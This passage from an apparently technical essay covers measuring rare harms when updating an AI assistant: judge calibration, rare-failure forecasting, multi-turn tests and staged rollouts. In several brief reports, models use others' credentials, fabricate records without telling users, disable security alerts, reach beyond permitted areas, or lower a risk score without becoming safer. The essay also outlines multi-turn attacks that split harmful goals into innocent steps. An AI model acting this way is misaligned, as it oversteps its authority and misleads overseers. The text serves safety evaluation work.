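$\bar Y_{\text{labeled}}$ is the harm rate people found in the labeled sample, $R_{\text{labeled}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flags, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags in the much larger unlabeled set. If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the unlabeled set, the sample probably happened to include too many harmful replies, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

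Suppose people label 10,000 replies and find 3 harmful ones, a rate of 30 per 100,000. The judge flags 13 of the same replies (130 per 100,000), but only 118 per 100,000 across a million others, a difference of 12. The best weight for this judge is about 0.15, so the estimate is $30-0.15\times12$, or about 28 per 100,000.

The adjustment is small because most of the flags are false alarms. Even unlimited labels from this judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 14%. If the judge flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless replies, the reduction would be about 85%. For rare harms, a developer gains far more from reducing a judge's false alarms than from running it on more replies.

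### A judge's errors can change with the model

Calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for every update can go wrong, as Fiedler shows using Youden's index, $J=s-f$. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies at the same rate.

In one experiment, two judges graded models' answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had an index of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with a single calibration produced a confident but wrong estimate that the better model was worse. In math the indexes were much closer (0.52 and 0.40). These models came from different companies and the judges were grading correctness, so a judge's index may differ less between successive versions of one assistant.

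A modest difference could mislead the developer in the worked example, though. Suppose the candidate has a true harm rate of 50 in 100,000, and its harmless replies are plainer than the baseline's, so the judge wrongly flags 0.07% of them instead of 0.1%. The reported rate is 115 in 100,000. Correcting it with the baseline's calibration gives about 17, so a candidate well above the tolerance looks safer than the baseline.

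Fiedler recommends estimating the index separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. But if a model gives harmful replies in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer would need about 500,000 conversations to collect 100 natural examples.

Real judges make errors that an update could easily affect. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that judges may favor longer replies or models from the same company. They may also pass a reply that contains harmful information because it includes a warning. An update that adds more warnings could therefore lower the reported harm rate without making anyone safer.

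Some systems use the model as its own judge, so the judge changes with every release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That is useful for finding misuse, but 1% is 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. When a new version is released, a change in the number of flags could come from the model's behavior or from its judging. A developer comparing two versions should use the same judge for both.

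A harm estimate can also be wrong if the judge accurately counts the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test of refusals but would not direct anyone in crisis to help.

### Failures too rare for the test

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of one million. Finding no failures in that test would show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, a bound 30 times the true rate.

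To get more information from each test prompt, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior being tested for. Normally a developer generates one reply and records whether it was harmful. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost certainly pass that test, but it is much riskier than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

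The method has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts $S(\psi)$ that score above each one: $\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$.
3. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert it back into a probability.

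The last step gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through one in a billion for the tenth-riskiest prompt and one in a million for the riskiest. Extending it gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest |
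|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

With one reply per prompt, the 1,000-prompt test would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

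If reply $i$ has probability $p_i$ of showing the behavior, the chance that at least one of $n$ replies shows it is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This can be high even when no single prompt is especially risky. In one study, forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Errors of that size make a forecast too inaccurate to compare with a tolerance of 30 in 100,000. A developer can still use the method to learn that a failure absent from the test is likely to appear at scale, which is a good reason to look for it before release.

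The probabilities themselves are hard to measure. Most of the experiments computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick but ignores every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt, too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. If the judge also wrongly flagged 0.1% of replies as harmful, those false alarms would hide any elicitation probability far below 0.1%.

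Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. They drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't study attackers who adapt.

### When the riskiest prompts are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

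An offline harm estimate can be wrong for three reasons. The top few scores contain random noise, which affects every model. The forecast extends a straight line through those scores, but the true relationship may be curved, which can push the forecast either way. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears after release, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 300 is an unusual attack, a test of 44 prompts will probably contain none. The top ten scores then describe only ordinary prompts, and no method of drawing the line can correct for the missing attacks.

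Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simulated grid with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14.

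Rewarding predictability alone is dangerous, because a model can become predictable by failing more often. In one version of the password game, the forecast improved greatly while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only training signals that would lower a prompt's risk. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the real toxic prompts.

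The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. A developer using this method would also produce a new candidate, which would need its own release tests. Those tests should include measurements not used in training, because a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Testing risky conversations more often

Stratified sampling is less ambitious. The developer sorts conversations into groups by risk, tests more from the risky groups, and weights the results by each group's share of real traffic. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of traffic and has a harm rate $h_g$, then

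$$H=\sum_g W_g h_g.$$

Suppose 1% of the assistant's conversations are on sensitive subjects, and these account for 18 of the 20 harmful conversations in every 100,000. The harm rate is then 1.8% in the sensitive group and about 2 in 100,000 among the rest. If a quarter of the test conversations come from the sensitive group, a test of about 27,000 conversations has the same standard error as a random sample of 163,000.

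Targeted sampling has a larger advantage over random sampling when failures are very rare. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about a certain pathogen, which make up 1 in 10,000. Its rate within that group is then 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 test conversations from the group without a failure would rule out a higher rate, while random sampling would need about 30 million.

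However, the developer has to know where the harm is. In the test of 27,000 conversations, about 20,000 come from the supposedly safe group. Even if all of them are harmless, the harm rate in that group could be as high as 15 in 100,000. A new kind of failure there could use up most of the tolerated increase of 10 in 100,000 over the baseline without appearing in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This risk has already affected how developers work. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access.

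Developers can also search for failures directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and adjust each new attempt based on what the model did. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a finding shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, because the auditor chose the conditions that produced it.

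### Harm that builds over a conversation

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) draws on the company's experience to recommend against relying on single prompts. Kumari describes the paper's example, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth."

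Some measurements support this. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports on STING, a testing system from the Swiss university EPFL. STING breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adapts each request to the agent's previous answers. Across 176 scenarios, these multi-turn attacks consistently succeeded more often than single prompts, and about twice as often for some models.

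Risk would accumulate even without escalation. In tests using single messages, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, up from 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. If each of five replies had an independent 1.4% chance of being inappropriate, 6.8% of conversations would contain at least one such reply. More generally, if $h_t$ is the chance that reply $t$ is the first harmful one, given that the earlier replies were safe, the harm rate over $T$ replies is

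$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

If the chance of a harmful reply starts at 20 in 100,000 and doubles with each reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a five-reply conversation is about 620 in 100,000. An offline test of only first replies would miss this increase and give an estimate of 20 in 100,000.

Replaying old conversations doesn't solve this. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded answer such as "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense if the new model asks a different question. The usual remedy is to have another language model play the user, so each message responds to what the new model just wrote. Anthropic recommends this, and gives the new model a failing grade if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate.

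*CompanionSafe* (2026) applies the idea to AI companions. One model plays a user who pushes toward a particular harm, and the companion model isn't given any information about what is being tested. The design includes 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), so a developer can see how the share of unsafe dialogues grows with length.

A simulated user may give up too early or push harder than real people do, so the business-agent paper recommends validating it before using it to judge anything. The result also has to be weighted by the share of real users who behave the same way, which must come from real traffic because the simulation can't supply it. If 20% of conversations with a pushy simulated user turn harmful, and one real user in 1,000 behaves that way, this behavior contributes 20 harmful conversations per 100,000, or 200 if one in 100 does.

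### When use changes after release

A model's harm rate can rise even if its behavior stays the same. In the stratified example, sensitive conversations were 1% of traffic. If people find the candidate more helpful on those subjects and their share doubles to 2%, the overall rate rises from 20 to 38 in 100,000. Testing by group lets the developer calculate beforehand that the model will exceed the tolerance once the share passes about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that people keep asking the same kinds of questions within each group.

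Attackers make that assumption unreliable because they look for prompts that work. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once for someone who makes 10,000, and others can then copy what worked. Suppose that at the time of testing, one conversation in 10 million uses a phrasing that reliably defeats the candidate's safeguards. If someone publishes the phrasing and its use rises to one conversation in 10,000, it adds 1,000 harmful conversations a week, enough to raise the total from the baseline to the tolerance.

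Developers can include known attacks in their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that combines four public safety evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A good score is evidence that a model resists those techniques, but attackers who see them fail will try others. Adaptive testing such as STING imitates real attackers better, though it covers only the strategies its automated attacker can find.

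New tools change the harm a mistake can cause. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent also applied the instruction to monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A test in which the model had no access to those alerts could not have produced this failure.

Small changes in the setup can also have large effects. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) covers an evaluation called Siren, which leaves something useful just outside the area where an agent may work. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked for or tried to reach things outside that area 21 to 32% of the time. When the standing instructions described the boundary and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. If a developer tests with those instructions but customers write their own, the actual rate could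 be ten times the estimate. The developer can address this by testing each combination of tools and instructions that customers will use, but customers may create new combinations later.

### What a wider confidence interval covers

A confidence interval covers sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test conversations. It can also cover error from the chance selection of the calibration set, as the variance formula above does. Both errors shrink with more conversations and more human labels.

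Collecting more data doesn't reduce bias, and can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose human reviewers remove all the false alarms, but the judge catches only 60% of harmful replies and the developer assumes it catches them all. A candidate just over the tolerance should pass the test of 163,000 conversations 5% of the time. With this judge, it passes about 93% of the time. With ten times as many conversations, it passes practically every time, because the interval narrows around an estimate that is too low.

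A developer can allow for a bias if it knows how large the bias could be. If the judge might catch as few as 60% of harmful replies, the test must show that the flagged rate is below 18 per 100,000 instead of below 30. But if the judge actually catches 90%, a candidate as safe as the baseline produces exactly 18 confirmed flags per 100,000 and passes only about 5% of the time. Uncertainty about the judge can therefore block good updates no matter how large the test is.

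The developer can't use the test results to set such a limit for an attack that nobody has tried or a tool that nobody has connected. Widening the interval by some chosen amount would be a guess, because the test has no data on those conditions.

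## How fast should a new model reach more users?

Live use can reveal problems that offline tests miss, but users may be harmed while the developer learns about them. A safe rollout speed depends on how bad the new model might still be and how soon the developer finds out about any harm.

### What each kind of exposure can reveal

Shadow running sends live messages to both models but shows users only the baseline's replies. The developer records and grades the candidate's replies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this method for high-risk medical uses because it tests accuracy and safety without risk to patients. Shadow running also uses none of the rollout budget, so the developer in the worked example could use it to collect the 163,000 conversations for the tolerance test.

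Shadow running resembles the deployment simulation of Williams and colleagues, but it uses current messages and can run the candidate on the live serving system. These differences should remove much of the error behind the calculator-hacking forecast. But users respond to the baseline's reply, so shadow running, like the simulation, tests only one candidate reply at a time. The developer also has to block or simulate actions such as deleting a file, and nobody acts on the candidate's advice.

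A canary release gives the candidate to a small share of users while the rest keep the baseline. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes it as comparing quality, speed and cost on live traffic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds triggers that automatically restore the baseline, such as data-leak alerts or an unusual pattern of tool calls. These triggers can take effect before anyone has confirmed harm.

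Staged expansion repeats the comparison with larger shares of users, which reveals rarer failures but delays good updates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage canary for retrained prediction models (not language models) on 13 data streams. When each retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved results on 11 of them. The score weighted all errors equally, so this is weak evidence about severe harms, but it shows that caution can make results worse.

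### How far the budget goes

For a candidate exactly at the tolerance, the rollout budget of 100 extra harmful conversations covers a million conversations, as calculated earlier. Now suppose the offline estimate could be as wrong as the calculator-hacking forecast, so that the true rate might be 21 times the baseline's. That is 420 in 100,000, or 400 more than the baseline, and the budget covers only

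$$\frac{100}{0.004}=25{,}000\ \text{conversations}.$$

The candidate model takes about 25 minutes to reach 25,000 conversations if every user has it, and 42 hours if one user in a hundred does. The first stage has to be small because the developer can't yet rule out a high rate of harm. Once early results rule that out, the same safety budget covers far more conversations.

### Dividing the risk among stages

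Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. Let $R_t$ be the total extra harm after stage $t$, $B$ the budget and $T$ the number of stages. They require

$$\Pr(R_T < B)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Exceeding the budget is called ruin. The algorithm gives each stage its own error probability $\Delta_t$, the accepted chance that the stage exhausts the budget if earlier stages haven't. Ruin by the end of stage $t$ means that the budget had already run out or that it ran out in this stage, so

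$$\Pr(R_t\ge B)\;\le\;\Pr(R_{t-1}\ge B)+\Delta_t\,\Pr(R_{t-1}<B).$$

Subtracting both sides from one gives $\Pr(R_t<B)\ge(1-\Delta_t)\Pr(R_{t-1}<B)$. Applying this at every stage gives

$$\Pr(R_T<B)\;\ge\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\Delta_t).$$

The guarantee holds if the product is at least $1-\delta$. With equal shares, each stage gets

$$\Delta_t = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}.$$

With five stages and $\delta=0.05$, each stage has an error probability of 1.02%. The developer can also save part of the budget or error probability for later stages, and doesn't have to fix the number of stages in advance.

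The size of each stage comes from a posterior estimate, which combines a prior belief about the candidate with the results so far. Let $\mu$ be the estimated extra harm per conversation, $s$ the uncertainty in that estimate (its standard deviation), and $v$ the variance of extra harm in a single conversation. In slightly simplified form, the next stage is the largest number of conversations $m$ that satisfies

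$$m\mu + z\sqrt{m^2s^2+mv}\;\le\;B-R_{t-1},$$

where $z$ is 2.32 for an error probability of 1.02%. The left-hand side is a pessimistic forecast of the stage's extra harm, and the right-hand side is the remaining budget. Squaring turns this into a quadratic equation, so the algorithm needs no simulation. The full version also allows for uncertainty about $R_{t-1}$, since nobody sees what the baseline would have done in the candidate's conversations.

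Uncertainty about the rate contributes $ms$, which grows in proportion to the stage's size, while the contribution from chance grows only with the square root of that size. Early stages are therefore small mainly because the developer doesn't know the rate. Each stage reduces $s$, which allows the next stage to be larger unless the results are bad enough to raise $\mu$ or use up the budget.

The algorithm stops expanding the rollout at half of the users, the share that gives the most precise comparison between the two versions. Whether to then release the new model to everyone is a decision about the harm tolerance.

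### How the algorithm performed

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each, repeating each setting 5,000 times. They tested outcomes that were normally distributed, correlated between the two versions, or yes-or-no, and outcomes with frequent extreme values. The budget ran out in about 1.2% of runs, below the allowed 5%, so the algorithm was more cautious than necessary.

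The algorithm failed in a fifth setting, where the new version got worse at every stage. It sizes each stage from past results, so it kept admitting too many users. An AI model's results could also worsen from stage to stage if the first users are employees or enthusiasts and attackers arrive later.

In another set of simulations, the new version started out worse than the old one and then improved. With a small budget and a strict error probability, the rollout could fail to reach half of the users. Saving budget for later stages made expansion faster, because some was left once the new version had become good. A standard bandit algorithm, which shifts users toward whichever version looks better, didn't stay within the budget and started either too aggressively or too slowly, depending on its settings.

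They also used data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where Mao works. With part of the budget saved for later, the algorithm produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen. This is limited support, because privacy rules kept individual records out of the study, so the researchers simulated them from group averages.

### What changes when harm is rare

The yes-or-no outcomes in those simulations occurred 42% and 58% of the time. When only 20 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, the normal approximation can fail in the same way as the t-test did earlier. If the first stage has 1,000 conversations and the candidate's true rate of harmful conversations is 60 in 100,000, there is a 55% chance that none of the 1,000 is harmful. The algorithm then treats the candidate as perfectly safe and gives it half of the next stage's conversations. If that stage lasts a week,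 the candidate handles 5 million conversations and produces about 2,000 extra harmful ones, which is 20 times the budget.

Li and colleagues offer a version for outcomes that aren't normally distributed. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At a 1.02% error probability, however, it needs a margin of about 9.8 standard deviations instead of 2.3. They report no numerical results for it.

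A better choice for rare harms is to keep the division of risk and replace the normal distribution with one for counts. In the worked example, suppose the developer assumes the worst plausible rate of 420 in 100,000 for the first stage and afterwards relies on the results. Extra harm is the observed count minus what the baseline's rate predicts. If the candidate turns out exactly as safe as the baseline, five stages at 1.02% each look like this:

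| Stage | Conversations with the candidate | Share of one week's traffic | Harmful conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,500 | 0.2% | 4 |
| 2 | 240,000 | 2.4% | 48 |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 12% | 240 |
| 4 | 2.8 million | 28% | 560 |
| 5 | 4.3 million | 43% | 860 |

The first stage is smaller than 25,000 because even a candidate at the assumed worst rate might by chance produce more harmful conversations than expected. It is still large enough to be informative, since a rate of 420 in 100,000 would produce about 82 harmful conversations instead of 4.

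If the candidate's rate is 60 in 100,000, the developer finds about 12 harmful conversations in the first stage, and the second stage shrinks from 240,000 conversations to about 89,000. After two stages the developer has seen about 65 harmful conversations, compared with the 33 expected from a candidate at the tolerance. That is enough to withdraw the candidate, after using about 43 of the 100 extra harms in the budget.

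The growth in the table can't continue indefinitely. Even if the developer knew that both models had a rate of exactly 20 in 100,000, the count in a stage of more than about 9 million conversations would exceed the budget too often by chance.

The table also assumes harms are independent. If each affected user has five harmful conversations instead of one, the counts vary more, and the first stage has to shrink to about 14,000.

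### LinkedIn's earlier rule

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the framework LinkedIn developed to balance speed, quality and risk. The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and employees chose how to expand each one to more users. In 2015 they used over 300 sequences of stages. An experiment typically went through four stages of about six days each, and spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%.

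SQR gives each stage a different purpose. Small early stages limit damage and should end as soon as the risk is acceptable. The release then stays at 50% of users for at least a week to allow a precise measurement. Two more phases are optional: brief checks that the computers can handle the load, and a long comparison with a few users who keep the old version.

For the early stages, SQR defines risk as

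$$\text{risk}=|\text{relative change}|\times\text{share of users affected}\times\text{share given the new version}.$$

If a candidate triples the harm rate for everyone who has it, and 5% of users have it, the risk is $2\times1\times0.05=0.1$, a 10% rise in total harm. The rule is to choose the largest stage whose risk is below the limit set for each measure. It also sets a minimum for both the share of users affected and the share who have the candidate, so a very bad change counts as risky even if few people encounter it.

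SQR would need stricter settings for AI harms. It accepts a 20% chance of expanding a version that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one, because LinkedIn could identify bad experiments quickly by other means. If the evidence is inconclusive after seven days, SQR expands the release. Evidence about rare harms from a small rollout stage is nearly always inconclusive, so SQR would expand almost every time. A developer worried about severe harm should hold or withdraw the version when the evidence is inconclusive.

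Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments using the rule. It recommended expanding 58% of them after one day, and none of those recommendations changed after a full week of data. Under the rule, 71% of the experiments reached half of users, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. These results show that the rule was fast and consistent, but they don't show that the versions it expanded were harmless.

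SQR also assesses each stage separately, so the total risk can be unacceptable even when the risk at each stage is acceptable. Li and colleagues solve this within a single release by having all stages share one risk budget, but a developer that makes many releases also needs a limit across them.

### Looking at the data more than once

Checking continuously during a rollout invalidates an ordinary statistical test, just as it does before release. If two versions are identical, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

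Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found developers at Netflix making this mistake with canary releases. They replaced the ordinary tests with sequential ones, whose p-values satisfy

$$\Pr(p_n\le\alpha\ \text{for some } n)\;\le\;\alpha$$

when the new version is no worse. The words "for some $n$" make the difference: the developer can check after every observation and stop at any time, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below $\alpha$.

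In one canary release, the new software increased the delay before a video started, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test caught it in about 11 seconds. The old method would have taken 30 minutes or longer. A second rule ends a test when the data show that any difference is too small to matter, so a good version doesn't stay in testing forever.

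Netflix had many events per second, while a 1% canary in the worked example produces about three harmful conversations a day. Lindon and colleagues warn that tests take longer when events arrive slowly. They also warn that their method for counts assumes a steady pattern of events, which daily changes in use may disrupt. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides sequential tests of this kind, including for rates that vary over time.

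A simple version shows how such a test works. Give the candidate and the baseline equal numbers of comparable conversations at the same time. If they are equally safe, each harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either, whatever the hour. If the candidate is three times as harmful, three out of four come from the candidate. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 for each harmful conversation with the candidate, and by 0.5 for each one with the baseline:

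$$M=1.5^{\,a}\times0.5^{\,b}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two counts. When the models are equally safe, the next harmful conversation multiplies the score by $\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=1$ on average, so the score does not tend to rise. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can withdraw the candidate as soon as the score reaches 20. That takes eight harmful conversations in a row with the candidate, or 13 if the baseline has had three.

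If the candidate's true rate is 60 in 100,000, the score reaches 20 after about 25 harmful conversations on average. That takes roughly 31,000 conversations with each model, during which the candidate causes about 12 extra harms. A candidate only slightly above the tolerance takes much longer to detect, so the stage limits are still needed.

### A budget that grows with use

Conservative bandits offer another way to control exposure. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options of unknown value, and the usual algorithms try every option often enough to find the best. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add the condition that total reward must never fall below a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned:

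$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_{I_i}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

$I_i$ is the option chosen in round $i$, $\mu_{I_i}$ is its average reward, $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward, and $\alpha$ is the accepted loss. Each use of the baseline adds a credit of $\alpha\mu_0$. The algorithm selects the option with the highest optimistic reward estimate, then uses a pessimistic estimate to check whether the credit covers the possible loss from using that option. If it doesn't, the algorithm uses the baseline.

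Saving all the credit before experimenting also satisfies the condition, but multiplies the reward lost while learning. Alternating between saving and experimenting adds only a term proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to that loss, and Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that such algorithms are too cautious in practice, staying on the baseline for very long periods before any real exploration.

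The definition of reward matters a lot when harms are rare. If each harmless conversation earns a reward of 1, accepting a 10% loss of reward allows about 10,000 harmful conversations in 100,000. The developer should instead limit total harm directly, for example to 5% above the baseline's total. In the worked example, that limit allows 100 extra harmful conversations a week. A candidate whose harm rate might be 420 in 100,000 could then receive 0.25% of traffic, and one known to be exactly at the tolerance could receive 10%.

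The candidate at the tolerance could never reach all users under this limit, because a full release would raise total harm by 50%. The limit suits a trial, but the developer has to decide separately to end the trial.

The condition above also applies to average reward, so bad luck can make actual losses worse. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies its condition to the reward actually collected. This is closer to what a developer needs when harm is permanent, since a good average doesn't help a user who has been injured.

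### Harm reported late or never

So far we have assumed that the developer learns of each harmful conversation immediately. If that were true, the speed of the rollout would hardly matter, because it takes about the same number of conversations to detect a problem at any speed. A slow rollout helps mainly because reports take time to arrive, and fewer harmful conversations happen in the meantime.

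If reports take $d$ weeks, the candidate might add $e$ harms per conversation, and the assistant handles $N$ conversations a week, the candidate's share of traffic should be at most

$$q\;\le\;\frac{B}{e\,N\,d}.$$

If a new model may cause an excess of 400 harmful conversations in 100,000, the limit is 0.25% of traffic with a delay of one week and 0.06% with a delay of four weeks. The delay includes the time to withdraw a model. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In the worked example, a day of full traffic with an excess of 400 in 100,000 would add about 5,700 harmful conversations.

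Sadeghian and colleagues separate measures that need labels, which lag by however long the labels take to arrive, from measures based only on incoming data, which are current. For an assistant, the current measures could cover tool calls and replies that an automated judge flags, while injuries and financial losses belong with the delayed measures. Expanding to more users based only on the current measures assumes that the harms that take longer to detect will turn out to be acceptable.

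Some harms go unreported. If people report one harmful outcome in ten, a developer who stops after 100 reported extra harms has allowed about 1,000. The developer can correct for this by dividing the count by the reporting rate, provided they know the rate and it is the same for both models. The rates could differ if the candidate is better at reassuring people, in which case it could cause more harm and still receive fewer complaints.

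### Harms that a small first stage cannot contain

A small stage limits the number of conversations but not the damage each one can do, so it can't contain the irreversible and catastrophic harms described earlier, such as an agent deleting files that exist nowhere else. It also includes far too few conversations to reveal the rarest of these harms in advance.

Harm can also spread beyond the users in the stage. One programmer might put faulty code written by the candidate into software that a million people use. Li and colleagues assume in their algorithm that one user's version doesn't affect anyone else, and their budget doesn't include harm to people outside the stage.

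The comparison can also miss harm that spreads from users to other people. Suppose 1% of users have the candidate, and a criminal among them uses it to write scam messages to people chosen at random. About 99% of the victims who use the assistant have the baseline. Both groups are scammed at the same rate, so comparing them shows no difference, however many people lose money.

Other harms depend on scale or time. If millions of people receive the same bad financial advice on the same day, their reactions can move a market, which a few thousand people could not do. Emotional dependence on an assistant may take months to develop, and the candidate could reach every user before then.

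For these harms, the developer can stage what the model may do as well as who may use it. For example, a candidate could answer questions for many users before it gets permission to send messages, change files or spend money for any of them.

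## How should one budget cover many updates?

A rollout budget limits the extra harm from one release and starts afresh with the next. Suppose the developer in the worked example approves any candidate that is at most half as harmful again as the model it replaces. Each approved candidate becomes the next baseline, so the permitted number of harmful conversations per 100,000 compounds:

$$20\;\to\;30\;\to\;45\;\to\;67.5\;\to\;101.25.$$

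After four updates, the assistant can produce about 10,100 harmful conversations a week instead of 2,000, even though every update passed. With five updates in a year, the number OpenAI counted for GPT-4o, the limit would reach about 152 per 100,000.

Small declines add up, even though most updates won't be as bad as the rule allows and some will be improvements. If each update raises the harm rate by 5%, twenty updates take it from 20 to 53 per 100,000. These declines are also hard to detect one update at a time. The developer would need about 25 million labeled conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, but only about 40,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the total increase between the original model and the twentieth update.

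### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug regulators face the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by no more than a set margin. *Biocreep* is the gradual loss of benefit when each approved treatment becomes the standard that the next is tested against. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the effect of the drug it is tested against. Four successive drugs that each kept exactly half would leave a sixteenth of the original effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves, where some trials allowed relative margins above 1.5, similar to the 50% increase above.

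Biocreep seems less common than this arithmetic suggests. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated one trial against a placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients on each treatment, and repeated the series 1,000 times for each setting. They found biocreep rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed between trials. In one such setting, the share of patients whom any of the drugs could help fell from 95% to 45% over the series. In the first simulations, the comparison drug was always the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit, which also helps prevent biocreep.

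*Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) found that new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average in 63 completed trials. It concluded that a general decline was not imminent, but that regulators could still approve individual treatments that are truly worse.

Careless trials increase the danger. If 10% of patients end up on the other treatment, the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that this can raise the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment from 2.5% to 8–10%. Similarly, a judge that misses harmful replies can let a worse model pass, and the next update is then compared against that model.

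### Comparing every candidate with one fixed model

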